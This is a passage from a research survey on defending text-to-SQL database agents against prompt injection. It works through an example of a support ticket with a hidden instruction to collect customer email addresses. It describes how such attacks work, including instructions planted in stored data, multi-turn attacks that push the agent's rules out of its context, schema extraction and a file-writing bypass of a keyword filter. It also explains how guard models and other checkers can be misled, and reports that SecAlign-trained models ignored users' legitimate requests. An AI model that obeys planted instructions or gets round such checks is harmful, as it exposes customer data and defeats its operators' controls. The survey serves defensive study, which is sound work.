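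The four models answered the specific requests correctly in 80% to 98% of 204 sets. The prompt told them to give SQL for any other reading that the request supported, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 returned both readings for the open request in only 58% of the sets where it could compute both. The rate was 48% for GPT-6 Sol, 31% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 15% for GPT-6 Luna. When a model missed a reading, it could usually compute it if asked for it alone. In the 22 sets where several rows tied for first or last place, no model returned both readings more than once.

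The choice can greatly change the answer. One BIRD question asks how many accounts in North Bohemia have made a transaction with a certain bank. BIRD's reference statement counts rows after a join and returns 2,260, while counting each account once gives 55.

Comparing a statement with a specification is useful only if the two are unlikely to contain the same mistake. Models tend to favour the same readings, so a specification and a statement from two different models can agree on something the user never meant. In the film example, all four models gave the average of the daily prices as their main answer. On 17 BIRD questions, all four returned a reading different from the reference.

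An attacker can also exploit ambiguity. If the request doesn't say what "revenue" includes, an agent will look for a definition and may find a planted one, like the false multiplier in the example from Wang and colleagues. A specification written from the request and the trusted schema alone could at least mark such a term as unresolved. The definition would then come from the user or an approved list rather than from a file of unknown origin.

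### Asking the user

Asking for clarification helps considerably. In *Beyond Correctness*, a Claude Opus 4.8 agent answered 22.8% of the questions in the smaller set correctly without asking anything and 74.3% when it could ask. Every question in this set was solvable with full clarification, so most of the difference reflects missing information. The questions had an average of 3.6 ambiguities each, and the agent asked about only 2.6 of them. It guessed at some of the others, and lucky guesses count as correct answers.

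The agent often identified questions that it then failed to ask. When the researchers told it to list its questions first, it listed 4.1 on average but asked only 3.3, because after a few answers it became confident and started writing SQL. The researchers then moved the list from the prompt into software that rejected a final statement until the agent had asked or explicitly dropped every question. The share of ambiguities it covered rose from 80.8% to 87.5%, and the share of wrong answers with an ambiguity left open fell from 10.5% to 8.2%. The gains are modest, but the mechanism is simple, and an intent specification could copy it by keeping each unsettled term as an empty field that blocks the query.

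*ABISS* (2026) reports that many failures occur after the model has obtained the clarification, when it has to write the correct SQL. In *BIRD-INTERACT*, by contrast, GPT-5 failed partly because it was bad at asking for clarification. It completed only 8.67% of the tasks in a set dialogue and 17.00% when it could choose its own steps, but its results improved significantly when it was given the clarifications that two other models had obtained.

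Xu and colleagues suggest that systems should often answer instead of asking for clarification. Their method uses one model call to list the possible readings and separate calls to answer each, then shows the user the results and explains how they differ. Compared with giving a single answer, this raised the share of open requests that received every reading by 29 to 63 percentage points. In simulated conversations, it needed about 35 to 41 fewer user turns per 100 requests than asking a clarifying question did. Commercial products mostly do less. According to the same paper, Snowflake's Cortex Analyst rejects questions it classifies as ambiguous and offers alternatives, while Databricks Genie asks for clarification where its administrators' instructions tell it to. It reports that when these assistants do answer, they give one reading and state it.

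Returning the results of both readings is a sensible default when the query only reads data the user is permitted to see, because both results go to the same person. It would be reckless when the query changes the database. For example, if a manager's request could mean either of two discounts, the system shouldn't grant both.

### When the next step depends on what the agent finds

Suppose the manager asks why complaints from Leeds rose last week and whether other cities have the same problem. The agent reads the Leeds tickets, finds several about kettles, and then needs to search every city's tickets for kettles. Nobody could have known to include kettles in the specification beforehand. A specification that allowed any search of the tickets would permit this query, but it would also permit most of what an attacker might want from that table.

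Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Secure AI Agents*, argue that general-purpose agents must be able to revise both their plans and their rules as they work. They accept that untrusted text can then influence the rules. They also explain that published results may hide the problem, because only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks require a revised plan or policy, so a defence that forbids revision loses very little there. A database agent, by contrast, revises its approach whenever a column holds unexpected values.

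Some requests don't specify the tasks, so the agent has to get them from the data. Jia and colleagues give the example "Complete my to-do list tasks." An agent that refuses to take tasks from the list is useless for this request, but one that takes them has no good way to recognise an item that someone else added. Ticket 4712 is a milder case, since the manager's request at least specified the customer and the kind of action.

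Xiang and colleagues propose letting a model judge the revisions but restricting what it reads. In the kettle example, the judging model would see the manager's request and a structured description of the change, but not the tickets. The description would show that the revision removes the city filter, adds a text filter on tickets.message and returns the same columns. A proposal to add customers.email would look out of place in that description, however persuasive the ticket behind it was. The model would have more trouble judging the word in the new text filter, because that word has to come from the tickets.

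### A checker that reads the planted text

The same restriction matters for every checker that contains a language model. Task Shield's model reads tool output to extract instructions from it, so a planted passage can contain instructions for the checker as well as the agent. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves Task Shield open to adaptive attacks. Xiang and colleagues make the same criticism of later defences. AgentArmor, for example, uses a language model to track how data flows through an agent's actions, and that model reads the raw text. DRIFT writes its plan from the user's request alone and has another model remove suspicious text, which reduces the risk but does not eliminate it.

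Software that compares syntax trees doesn't have this weakness, because instructions in a ticket can't change how a parser works. If a model judges the statement instead, planted text can reach it inside the SQL, since the misled model that wrote the query might copy a sentence into a comment, a column alias or a quoted value. A careful system would remove comments and aliases and replace quoted values with placeholders before showing the statement to a judge, but it would then have to check the values separately.

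### Harm that matches the specification

The more a user leaves to the assistant, the broader the specification and the less there is to check the query against. If the manager asks for "everything we know about our Leeds customers", that includes email addresses, so a planted line that makes the agent fetch them changes nothing. If the manager asks the assistant to tidy up old tickets, the specification has to allow DELETE or UPDATE statements, and its only real limit is the meaning of "old".

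The comparison also doesn't protect the wording of the answer, which a planted line can distort even after a correct SQL statement has run. For a count, the software can avoid this by printing the database's number directly. For a summary, it can display the rows beside the text or require a citation to the supporting rows for each claim. The manager could then check the summary's claims, but would notice a missing complaint only by reading the rows.

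Checking a query against the user's intent does not protect data when the user is the attacker. If an employee asks for all customers' email addresses, the specification will allow that query whether or not the employee has permission to see them. *Policy-Conditioned Constrained Decoding for Column-Level Access Control in Text-to-SQL* (2026) uses rules that limit how a query may use each column. A query may not use hidden columns at all, may use some columns only in conditions, and may use others only inside a count, sum or average. If no query can answer the question within the rules, the model has to refuse.

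Even these rules examine one statement at a time. Wang and colleagues warn that a series of individually legitimate queries can add up to a forbidden disclosure. Suppose that employees may see average discounts but not individual ones. Someone learns that 11 Leeds customers have an average discount of 10%, and that the average without customer 318 is 9%. Customer 318's own discount is then

$$11 \times 10 - 10 \times 9 = 20 \text{ per cent}.$$

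Each query had a clear purpose and returned only an average. To catch this, a system would have to remember what the person had already learned.

### What can the user approve?

The last resort is to show the user what the system is about to do. If the user can't read SQL, the system has to translate the query back into ordinary language.

*ROSE* (2026), a method for scoring text-to-SQL systems, includes a model-based version of this translation. A judge model first writes down what a correct answer should contain, then describes what the query does, and finally decides whether it answers the question. Writing down the requirements first should make the judge less likely to rationalise whatever the query does. But the judge also cites evidence from the query's result, so if it were used as a guard, it could read rows planted by an attacker.

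The assistant could explain its own SQL statement. In tests by Xu and colleagues, when a model's response stated how it had interpreted the question, the SQL matched that interpretation 99% to 100% of the time. Those tests did not include an attacker, though, and a ticket that causes a model to add email addresses to a query might also cause it to leave them out of the explanation.

Xu and colleagues describe a safer method, which they built for constructing tests. A program without a language model describes each query in words, covering its joins, filters, formulas, missing values and ties, and always produces the same text for the same SQL. On held-out BIRD questions, the four models answered 49% to 74% correctly from the original wording and 96% to 100% from these descriptions of the reference SQL. The descriptions therefore lose almost nothing that matters to the query. However, a busy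 manager might not read one, since a full description of even a short query has to mention many technical details.

A shorter message could report only the differences from the request, such as "You asked about Leeds. This query covers all cities." A manager can judge that without knowing SQL, and can also judge whether email addresses belong in the answer or whether customer 318 should get a discount. Whether a query should count rows or distinct accounts is much harder to judge from words alone, and seeing the two counts, 2,260 and 55, side by side probably helps more than any explanation. A manager who approves a 20% discount still may not know what the customer was promised, because that isn't on the screen.

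People also get tired of approving things, as Supabase acknowledges about its own approval setting. There seem to be no measurements of how quickly users of database assistants stop reading approval requests. BIRD-INTERACT models "user patience" as a fixed number of extra questions, three by default, and its simulated user does not become less careful as the questions continue.

Rough arithmetic shows why fatigue is likely. On Naik and colleagues' larger databases, Claude Sonnet 4 followed planted text only about once in 450 to 500 requests, so a user who had to approve every statement would see hundreds of harmless ones for each harmful one. If the system asked only when a detector raised an alarm, the false alarm rates that Zhang and colleagues report for general agents would still mean about 10 to 26 false alarms per 500 ordinary requests. Clarifying questions add to the load. *Beyond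 Correctness* had its agent ask up to ten questions before each statement, and accuracy rose to 88.9%, but nearly half of the questions concerned details that didn't matter or that the user couldn't answer.

It therefore seems best to ask the user only about changes to data and meanings that the user alone can settle. Xiang and colleagues consider ambiguity an even more fundamental reason than risk to involve people, because a perfect model couldn't resolve it alone. When a statement returns columns that the request gives no reason for, the software should refuse it without asking the user. Otherwise an attacker could plant the same line in fifty tickets and wait for a tired manager to click "allow".

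## Can training or filtering make a model ignore instructions in data?

If the model ignored the planted line in the Leeds ticket, nothing would prompt it to write the bad statement, and the manager would have less to approve. Developers can try to achieve this by changing how stored text looks in the prompt, training the model, or having another model inspect or trim the text first. In tests, attacks succeed much less often with these methods, but none offers the guarantee of a parameterised query.

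### Marking the stored text

The cheapest method needs no training. Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, call it spotlighting. The software alters untrusted text before it enters the prompt, and the developer's rules describe the alteration and tell the model not to obey anything written that way. They compared three alterations on GPT-3.5 Turbo:

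| Method | "The kettle broke" becomes | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | The kettle broke | roughly 50% to 60% |
| Delimiting | <<The kettle broke>> | about half as many |
| Datamarking | The^kettle^broke | 3.1% |
| Encoding (base64) | VGhlIGtldHRsZSBicm9rZQ== | 0.0% |

The test used 1,000 synthetic documents, each with a planted order to reply with one keyword and nothing else. The last two figures are for summaries. When the model answered questions about the documents, they were 8.0% and 1.8%. An attack counted as successful only if the keyword replaced the whole answer, so a proper summary that also contained the keyword counted as a failed attack. The Leeds customer wants something closer to that second outcome, with an agent that summarises the complaints properly and also fetches the addresses. (Hines and colleagues say that a looser count showed the same trends.)

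The researchers advise against relying on delimiters, because anyone who learns the symbols can type them into a document. For datamarking, they suggest a new random marker each time. If the marker has $k$ characters drawn from a set of $N$, an attacker guesses it with probability $1/N^k$, or about 1 in 24 million for five characters from a set of 30. But an attacker doesn't need to guess the marker if the model sometimes obeys marked text. Encoding gave the lowest attack success rates, but GPT-3.5 Turbo became much worse at ordinary tasks when it had to decode the text, so they recommend encoding only for stronger models.

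It isn't clear why spotlighting works, as Hines and colleagues acknowledge. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes tests in which Google inserted a marker after every eight characters of an email. Google found that the method worked mainly by breaking up the tokens of the phrases that trigger an attack. If so, its success depends less than one would hope on the model's ability to distinguish untrusted text.

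Marking data causes a problem for SQL generation that it doesn't cause for summarization. A model that reads "Leeds,^UK" in a marked sample row has to remove the marker when it writes the filter, or the filter will match no rows. Marking therefore suits long messages better than short values that a SQL statement has to copy exactly.

### Training on a ranking of sources

A marker shows where text came from, but a model must also be trained to use that information. Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *The Instruction Hierarchy*, trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to prioritize instructions by source. The developer's rules rank highest, followed by the user's messages and the model's own earlier output. Tool output, which would include query results, ranks lowest. The model should ignore any instruction that conflicts with a higher-ranking one, or refuse to continue if ignoring it is impossible.

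The researchers used language models to write much of the training material for GPT-3.5 Turbo. To teach it to accept instructions that fit together, they had a model invent requests, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, and split each into its parts. They then placed the parts at different ranks and trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer as if it had received the whole request. For conflicting instructions, they recorded the answer the model gave without the lower-ranking instruction, then trained it to give the same answer with that instruction present. This is close to the separation requirement, though training can enforce it only on the training examples.

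Resistance to attempts to extract the developer's rules improved by 63%. Resistance to jailbreaks, in which users try to get around a model's safety training, improved by over 30%, although the model had not been trained on jailbreaks. The model also began to ignore or refuse some harmless requests.

The ranking allows a model to follow a low-ranking instruction that serves the user's task, such as a web page's "click here" next to the score the user asked for. However, Wallace and colleagues trained their model to ignore every instruction it found while browsing or using a tool. This could cause errors with a database, because an agent often looks up the schema through a tool. A schema comment such as "divide by 100 to get pounds" then has the same rank as a customer's message, and a model that had learned to ignore both would get the refunds wrong. A developer can put schema comments among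 the system's rules instead, but must first decide which ones to trust.

### Training on planted instructions

In *StruQ*, Chen, Piet and colleagues (2024) use only two ranks, instruction and data. They compare the ordinary prompt to early telephone networks, which carried control tones and callers' voices on the same line. One caller made free calls with a toy whistle that produced one of those tones. The telephone system eventually separated the two signals. StruQ similarly gives developers separate inputs for instructions and data, although its software still joins them into one sequence of tokens before the model reads them.

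The software places reserved tokens between the instruction and the data. It also deletes any text in the data that could turn into one of these tokens. It repeats the deletion until nothing changes, because removing one such string may join the pieces of another. An attacker therefore can't forge the boundary by copying the template's labels into a ticket.

Half of the training examples are ordinary. Most of the others have an extra instruction planted in the data, sometimes after a fake answer to the real task. The model always learns to answer the real task. If $x$ is the whole prompt and $y_w$ the right answer, training minimises

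$$-\log p(y_w \mid x),$$

which makes the right answer more likely. In tests on Llama-7B and Mistral-7B, hand-written attacks that had succeeded in up to 96% of cases now succeeded in 2% at most, with almost no loss of usefulness. The strongest computer-generated attack fell only from 97% to 58% on Llama and from 99% to 56% on Mistral. Chen and colleagues suspect that training on unrelated commands doesn't fully prepare a model for planted text that fits the task. A request for customers' details, in a ticket that the assistant reads to find out about customers, fits its task rather well.

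SecAlign, by several of the same researchers, also shows the model the wrong answer. In an example from Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, the task is to write a short program that checks for prime numbers, and the data contains an unrelated question about dinosaurs. The right answer $y_w$ is the program, and the wrong answer $y_l$ is a reply about dinosaurs. For any answer $y$, let

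$$r(y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)},$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the original. This number is positive if the answer has become more likely since training began and negative if it has become less likely. Training minimises

$$-\log \sigma\bigl(\beta\,[\,r(y_w) - r(y_l)\,]\bigr).$$

The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and the constant $\beta$ controls how far the model may move from the original model. The loss falls when the right answer becomes more likely relative to the wrong one.

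The paper reports that the strongest attack on Llama-3-8B succeeded 8% of the time and hand-written attacks 0% of the time. *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) notes that the original results for StruQ and SecAlign came mainly from one planted instruction, to print a fixed phrase. In its tests of the trained models on more varied tasks, results for computer-generated attacks differed significantly from the published ones.

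### When the model ignores the user

A worse problem with SecAlign is that it can make a model ignore the user's request. *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) applied it to a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, and the share of AgentDojo tasks that the model completed when it was not under attack fell from 59.8% to 6.2%. SecAlign's training had always put the planted instruction at the end of the data, so the model had learned to ignore the last instruction, which in an agent's prompt is often the user's request. When a user asked for a rent payment to match a landlord's notice, a model trained with this fault returned nothing.

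Meta-SecAlign puts about half of the planted instructions at the beginning of the data instead. It also uses the model's own earlier answers as training examples, because examples from another model teach it a different style along with the security lesson. Changing the position alone raised completed AgentDojo tasks from 15.5% to 84.5%. (This exceeds the untrained model's 59.8%, partly because training happened to stop Llama from getting stuck in loops.)

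These results are percentages from a 2026 update of the paper. SEP is Zverev and colleagues' test with stray harmless commands, described earlier.

| Model | Attack success, SEP | Attack success, AgentDojo | AgentDojo tasks completed without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, untrained | 99.7 | 14.7 | 59.8 |
| with SecAlign | 12.4 | 0 | 6.2 |
| with Meta-SecAlign | 4.0 | 1.9 | 84.5 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, untrained | 98.9 | 26.7 | 89.7 |
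| with Meta-SecAlign | 6.4 | 2.2 | 87.6 |
| GPT-5 | 52.6 | 0.2 | 80.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.6 | 2.3 | 92.8 |

SecAlign scored a perfect 0% on AgentDojo because its agent did almost nothing. The two commercial models hardly ever carried out the harmful actions in AgentDojo, but they followed the harmless commands in SEP more than half the time. They can be compared only loosely with the open models, because the researchers had to test them together with whatever other defences their developers run. Wang and colleagues found a similar contrast in their tests of database services, where Databricks refused forbidden actions but accepted false documents. A planted line asking the assistant to leave out complaints about kettles is probably closer to SEP's harmless commands than to AgentDojo's harmful actions, so a low AgentDojo score gives little assurance that the manager's summary will include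 those complaints.

Training like this seems to make a model better at handling tickets, which are full of orders and requests that customers address to the staff. Chen and colleagues asked both versions of the Llama model to rephrase sentences worded as orders without carrying them out. The untrained model managed this in 19.8% of cases and the trained one in 78.9%, an improvement that would be useful at a support desk even without any attacks.

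All the trained models here need the software to mark correctly which text is data. The tests also did not cover planted instructions spread over several messages, although a query that returns 50 tickets would let an attacker do this.

Defences tested on fixed attacks have done much worse against attackers who adapt to them. On the same benchmark, Chen and colleagues report that fixed attacks on Meta-SecAlign's Llama succeeded in 0.5% of cases and adapted attacks in 47.1%. Adapted attacks succeeded in 98.1% of cases against the model without this training, so the training roughly halved the rate. More recent training may do better, since Peng and colleagues report a 9.0% attack success rate for Qwen, though they used a different kind of attacker.

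### Giving data its own representation

In all of these methods, a word starts with the same internal representation whether it comes from an instruction or a ticket. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) gives the word a different one in each case.

A model represents each token as a long list of numbers, its embedding. ASIDE leaves the embeddings of instructions alone. For data, it takes the numbers in pairs and rotates each pair by 90 degrees:

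$$\begin{pmatrix} a \\ b \end{pmatrix} \mapsto \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} a \\ b \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} -b \\ a \end{pmatrix}.$$

The rotation loses no information and adds no parameters to train. The model learns to use the rotated version through ordinary instruction training, without examples of attacks. Since the software applies the rotation according to where the text came from, nothing a customer types can undo the rotation.

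Across six models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, separation scores were 12.3 to 44.1 percentage points higher than with the same training on an unmodified model. Average attack success fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one set of planted instructions in text, but only from 45.6% to 28.1% and from 45% to 36% on two others. To check that rotating the embeddings was responsible, the researchers gave the planted words their unrotated embeddings, and the model then carried out the planted instruction almost twice as often.

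A simple classifier could tell instruction tokens from data tokens in ASIDE's first layer with perfect accuracy, yet over a quarter of the attacks in the harder tests still succeeded. So even when a model's first layer distinguishes instructions from data, the model may still follow instructions in the data. Adding examples of attacks to the training might help, and Zverev and colleagues suggest combining this with ASIDE. They tested only single exchanges, whereas a database agent reads new data after every statement.

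An earlier method adds a learned signal to each token's embedding instead of rotating the embedding. Zverev and colleagues found that this signal weakened in later layers, so *Stronger Enforcement of Instruction Hierarchy via Augmented Intermediate Representations* (2025) also adds it inside the intermediate layers.

A company that rents its model from OpenAI or Google can't retrain it or rotate its embeddings. But it can choose a model whose developer has done such training, and it can put a filter between the database and the model.

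### A guard that reads the results first

Pedro and colleagues took the second approach in LangShield, a package of defences for LangChain that also checks SQL statements. After the database runs a statement, a separate guard model reads the results and reports whether they seem to contain an attack. If it reports one, the software stops before the main model sees the results.

The team tried three versions of the guard on 60 planted texts that its security analysts had written. The detection rates in per cent were:

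| What the guard model gets | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| The results alone | 55 | 98 |
| The results and the user's question | 88 | 95 |
| The same, with an order to write down its reasoning first | 100 | 93 |

GPT-3.5 clearly benefited from seeing the question, presumably because knowing what the user wanted makes an instruction easier to spot. GPT-4's decline from 98% to 93% is a difference of three texts and may well be due to chance. Rebuff, an open-source detector not specific to databases, caught 78% with GPT-3.5 and 80% with GPT-4.

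Pedro and colleagues chose the third version with GPT-3.5 because of its perfect score, so it would probably have scored slightly lower on new texts. They then tested it on 1,120 texts, and it caught all but about five (99.55%). Many of these texts were machine-written variants of the analysts' originals, so they provide less evidence than 1,120 separately written texts would. The guard also raised no false alarms on 150 clean results that GPT-4 wrote for the test.

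The guard model is fairly slow, taking 147 seconds to check the 60 planted texts. Adding a small specialised classifier that checks each row first, and passes on only the ones it classifies as clean, reduced this to 64 seconds, or about one second per text. That saving depends on the classifier catching most attacks. In practice nearly all results are clean, and the guard model still has to run on those.

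### What no false alarms in 150 results means

A guard that wrongly flags 2% of clean results would still get through 150 of them without an alarm about once in 20 tests, since

$$0.98^{150} \approx 0.048.$$

The test therefore can't rule out a false alarm rate of about 2%. Suppose that is the true rate, and that the support desk's assistant handles 10,000 results, of which one contains planted text. The guard will almost certainly catch that one, and it will also flag about 200 harmless results. In general, if a share $\pi$ of the results contain planted text, the guard detects a share $d$ of those, and it wrongly flags a share $f$ of the clean ones, then

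$$\Pr(\text{planted} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}.$$

With $\pi = 0.0001$, $d = 0.9955$ and $f = 0.02$, 0.5% of alarms are real attacks, or about one in 200. Anyone who investigates the alarms may well have stopped looking carefully by the time they reach a real attack.

The guard's usefulness depends mainly on its false alarm rate. Detection is already nearly perfect, so raising the detection rate to 100% would make almost no difference. To get one false alarm for each real attack, the guard would have to flag only 1 clean result in 10,000, and supporting that claim would require a test of about 30,000 clean results without a single alarm. If attacks were more common, a larger share of the alarms would be real. With planted text in 1 of every 100 results, that share would be about a third, even at a false alarm rate of 2%.

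The actual rate might be much lower than 2%, but it might be higher at a support desk, because real customers write things that sound like attacks. A customer might ask the company to disregard an earlier message because the parcel has now arrived, or to delete an old address. GPT-4's clean examples may not include such sentences.

The harm from a false alarm depends on what the software does next. LangShield leaves this to the application and suggests showing an error message. With that approach and a false alarm rate of 2%, one ordinary question in 50 would go unanswered. A malicious customer could also write an obviously suspicious ticket so that every question that returned it would fail. Removing only the flagged row would keep the assistant working, but a false alarm would then remove a real complaint from the summary without the manager noticing. It would be better to list the removed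 tickets under the answer so that someone can read them.

Pedro and colleagues acknowledge that the guard makes mistakes and that targeted attacks may bypass it. Like any other checker built on a language model, it reads the planted text, which could mislead it.

### Cleaning the results

It may be easier to decide what data the agent needs and discard the rest than to decide whether a result is hostile, as a guard must. *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (Yu, Cheng and Liu, 2026) describes a method that asks the model, when it calls a tool, what data it expects, in what format, and within what limits. The model then extracts only the data that meets this description, and the rest never reaches the agent.

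This works well when the agent is looking up a value. If it is checking how the database spells Leeds, the result should be a short place name, so "LEEDS" or "Leeds, UK" would pass. A sentence asking for email addresses is not a place name, so it would not pass even if someone had put it in the city column.

The method can't remove much from the tickets' message column, because the manager wants to know what customers wrote and a message can contain anything. For long text, Yu and colleagues also check whether a model tries to call a tool when shown the text. If it does, they either reject the text or have the model remove the words that caused the call. The Leeds line would probably fail this check, because fetching addresses requires a query. An instruction to leave out complaints about kettles would pass, because following it requires no tool. The check might also remove innocent text,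 for example when a customer asks where a refund is and the model tries to look it up.

In tests on AgentDojo with three open models, combining the two steps kept the average attack success rate below 1%. For every 100 tasks completed, 0.2 to 1 attacks succeeded, compared with 3 to 6 for the best competing defence, which removes unneeded tools. But the agents completed only a moderate number of tasks, so the extraction may sometimes discard information they need. The tests used three fixed styles of attack, and the model that extracts the data also reads the planted text, so a determined attacker would probably do better.

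### Why use them at all?

Lowering the success rate helps even if it never reaches zero. Suppose a planted ticket had the same chance of success each time someone's question returned it as the average attack on Llama in AgentDojo. Without training, that chance would be 14.7%, and at least one success in ten requests would be about 80% likely. Meta-SecAlign would lower the chance per request to 1.9% and the chance of at least one success in ten to about 17%. After 100 requests, the chance of at least one success would be 85% even with the training, so the main benefit is that the company has more time to find the ticket and delete it. A guard that alerts someone to a suspicious ticket makes it more likely that the company will find it in time.

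Several defences together should work better than one, but probably not as well as multiplying their failure rates would imply. With a guard that misses 10% of planted texts and a trained model that follows 2%, only 0.2% would get through if the two failed independently. But the texts the guard misses are likely to be the ones most similar to normal business text, and the model may be more likely to follow those too.

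Most people who write to a support desk aren't attackers. Hines and colleagues point out that a model may act on an instruction that its author meant for a human reader. A customer who writes "please cancel my discount and send me a new kettle" wants an employee to deal with it, and an assistant that is only supposed to summarise the week's tickets should not change the discounts table. The customer won't keep rewording the ticket to get past a defence, so poor results against adaptive attackers are weak evidence of how well training works here. A company will receive far more tickets like this than planted ones, which is a good reason to train the model even if the company must assume that a skilled attacker can defeat the training.

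## Which database controls hold whatever the model was told?

A rule in the prompt can stop working as the conversation grows. In one attack that Wang and colleagues tested, a user asks harmless questions until the results push the rules out of the model's context, then makes a request that the agent would have refused at the start. Inside DB-GPT, this worked in 12% of cases with Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 and in 44% with DeepSeek V3.2. On BigQuery, it worked in 24%. Database privileges still apply however long the conversation gets, because the database checks them for every statement and the check doesn't depend on the conversation.

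Let $E(s)$ be everything that a statement $s$ reads or changes, and $P_a$ everything that the account $a$ may read or change. The database enforces

$$E(s) \subseteq P_a \quad \text{for every } s.$$

This applies to every statement, including those from a completely misled model, so nobody has to guess what a planted text might say. The weakness is that $P_a$, unlike an intent specification, does not change with the user's request.

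| Control | Enforced by | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only account | the database | the account can't change a table directly |
| Account tied to the person asking | the database, at login | no statement reaches data that this person couldn't reach without the assistant |
| Row-level security | the database | the account sees or changes only rows that match a rule |
| Restricted view | the database | the account sees only what the view returns |
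| Statement parser | software in front of the database | only listed kinds of statement run |
| Rewriting | software in front of the database | sensitive tables shrink to the permitted rows |
| Prewritten queries | the application | every statement has a structure that a developer chose |
| Limits on time, rows and cost | the database and the application | a request can't use more than a set amount |

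### An account that can't read email addresses

In PostgreSQL, an administrator could create this account for the manager's assistant:

```sql
CREATE ROLE complaints_reader LOGIN;
GRANT SELECT ON tickets TO complaints_reader;
GRANT SELECT (customer_id, name, city) ON customers TO complaints_reader;
```

The correct statement for the Leeds request still runs. Any statement that reads the email column fails with a permission error, even if the column appears only in an inner query. An INSERT into the tickets table fails too, so a model that followed the line planted in the Leeds ticket could neither collect the addresses nor write them where customer 204 would see them. However, the assistant can no longer look up an address when the manager needs one.

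LangShield doesn't set up accounts like this. Pedro and colleagues considered database roles but left them out because an administrator has to configure roles in the database, whereas their package works inside LangChain. They still recommend giving the assistant only the privileges it needs and keeping sensitive information that the model should never reach in separate tables or databases.

Keeping table names secret is a poor substitute for database controls. In *Unmasking Database Vulnerabilities*, Klisura and Rios (2024) sent text-to-SQL models random strings and questions about the schema, then had GPT-4 guess the tables from the SQL that came back. GPT-4 also wrote 30 further questions to fill the gaps. The guessed table names reached an F1 score of up to 0.99 for prompted models and 0.78 for fine-tuned ones. An F1 score of 1 means the attacker found every table and invented none. Telling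 the model to protect the schema had limited effect. The attacker does need to see the generated SQL, but many products display it so that users can check it.

### An account for each person

Most of these privileges lose their value if all users share one account. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a user asks a data agent for a data dictionary with sample rows from every tax table. The agent's shared account can read a table of taxpayers' personal details, so the answer includes rows from it, although the user has no right to see them.

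It is safest for the software to log in to the database as the user asking the question. The user's identity then comes from the company's login system, not the prompt, so false claims about access rights don't change what the database allows. Such claims misled DB-GPT in up to 24% of cases, depending on the model.

A common shortcut is for the application to log in with a shared account and store the user's ID in a session setting that the database's access rules use. This is reasonable when programmers write all the SQL but risky when a model does, because PostgreSQL lets ordinary accounts change such settings, and even a SELECT statement can do so by calling a function. Switching from a shared account to a personal one after login has a similar weakness, since a later statement can switch back.

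Personal database accounts work best against a user who seeks data they aren't permitted to see. They help less against instructions planted in data, because an assistant that reads a customer's message while working for a manager has the manager's privileges. The attacker in the OMNI-LEAK tests relied on this by waiting for a privileged colleague to ask a question.

### Row-level security and views

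Row-level security attaches a filter to a table. An invented table, staff_cities, could list which cities each employee looks after:

```sql
ALTER TABLE customers ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;
CREATE POLICY own_cities ON customers FOR SELECT
USING (city IN (SELECT city FROM staff_cities
                WHERE account = current_user));
```

Here current_user is the account that runs the statement. If the Leeds manager's assistant selects all customers, the database returns only those in Leeds, even if the model wrote the wrong filter or none. The database gives no error message, so a manager who asks how many customers the company has will get the number for Leeds, and the model may well present it as the total. The software should therefore state the scope beside the answer.

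The policy covers only the customers table, so a statement that reads tickets without joining them to customers would still return messages from every city until the tickets table has its own policy. PostgreSQL also exempts some accounts from these policies, including administrators and, by default, the table's owner. The agent in the Supabase demonstration used an exempt account.

A view is a stored query that other statements can treat as a table:

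```sql
CREATE VIEW complaint_counts AS
SELECT customers.city, tickets.opened_on, count(*) AS complaints
FROM tickets
JOIN customers ON customers.customer_id = tickets.customer_id
WHERE tickets.category = 'complaint'
GROUP BY customers.city, tickets.opened_on;
```

An assistant that can read only this view can report trends but can't see messages or addresses. It also never receives the Leeds customer's planted line, because the view leaves out the message column. By default, PostgreSQL runs a view with its owner's privileges, so the assistant needs no access to the underlying tables. This default can also defeat row-level security, because if the owner is exempt from a policy, everyone who reads the view bypasses it too, unless the developer changes an option.

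### "Read-only" by matching words

When developers don't control the accounts, or want a second barrier, they can put software between the model and the database. The crudest version looks for certain words, and it has already failed in a published tool. *CVE-2025-67509 Detail*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, describes a flaw in MySQLSelectTool, part of Neuron, a PHP framework for building AI agents. The tool was supposed to give agents read-only access to a MySQL database. It checked that each query's first word was an allowed one, such as SELECT, and searched the rest for forbidden words.

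The list of forbidden words omitted a MySQL feature that saves a SELECT statement's result as a file on the database server. Someone who could influence the agent, for example by prompt injection through a public chat page, could use it to write files of their choice. If a file was written to a folder served by a web server, the attacker may have been able to run code. Version 2.8.12 fixed the fault. According to NVD, the attack also required an account with MySQL's FILE privilege and a server that allowed writing to a useful location. Using an account without that privilege would have prevented the attack even with the faulty tool.

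An older entry, NVD's *CVE-2023-36189 Detail* (2023), says that a remote attacker could obtain sensitive information through SQLDatabaseChain, the component behind LangChain's SQL chain, in versions before 0.0.247. It classifies the fault as SQL injection. A later version, LangChain 0.1.0, was still open to attack. When Pedro and colleagues tested it with the default template, the chatbot executed whatever they asked for.

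(The magazine article by Pedro and colleagues gives this entry's number as CVE-2024-36189, which is almost certainly a misprint. Cybersecurity Help's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Adobe Experience Manager* lists that number among 142 faults in an unrelated product for managing websites, and NVD's *CVE-2024-36184 Detail* describes a neighbouring number as another fault in the same product.)

### A parser with a list of permitted parts

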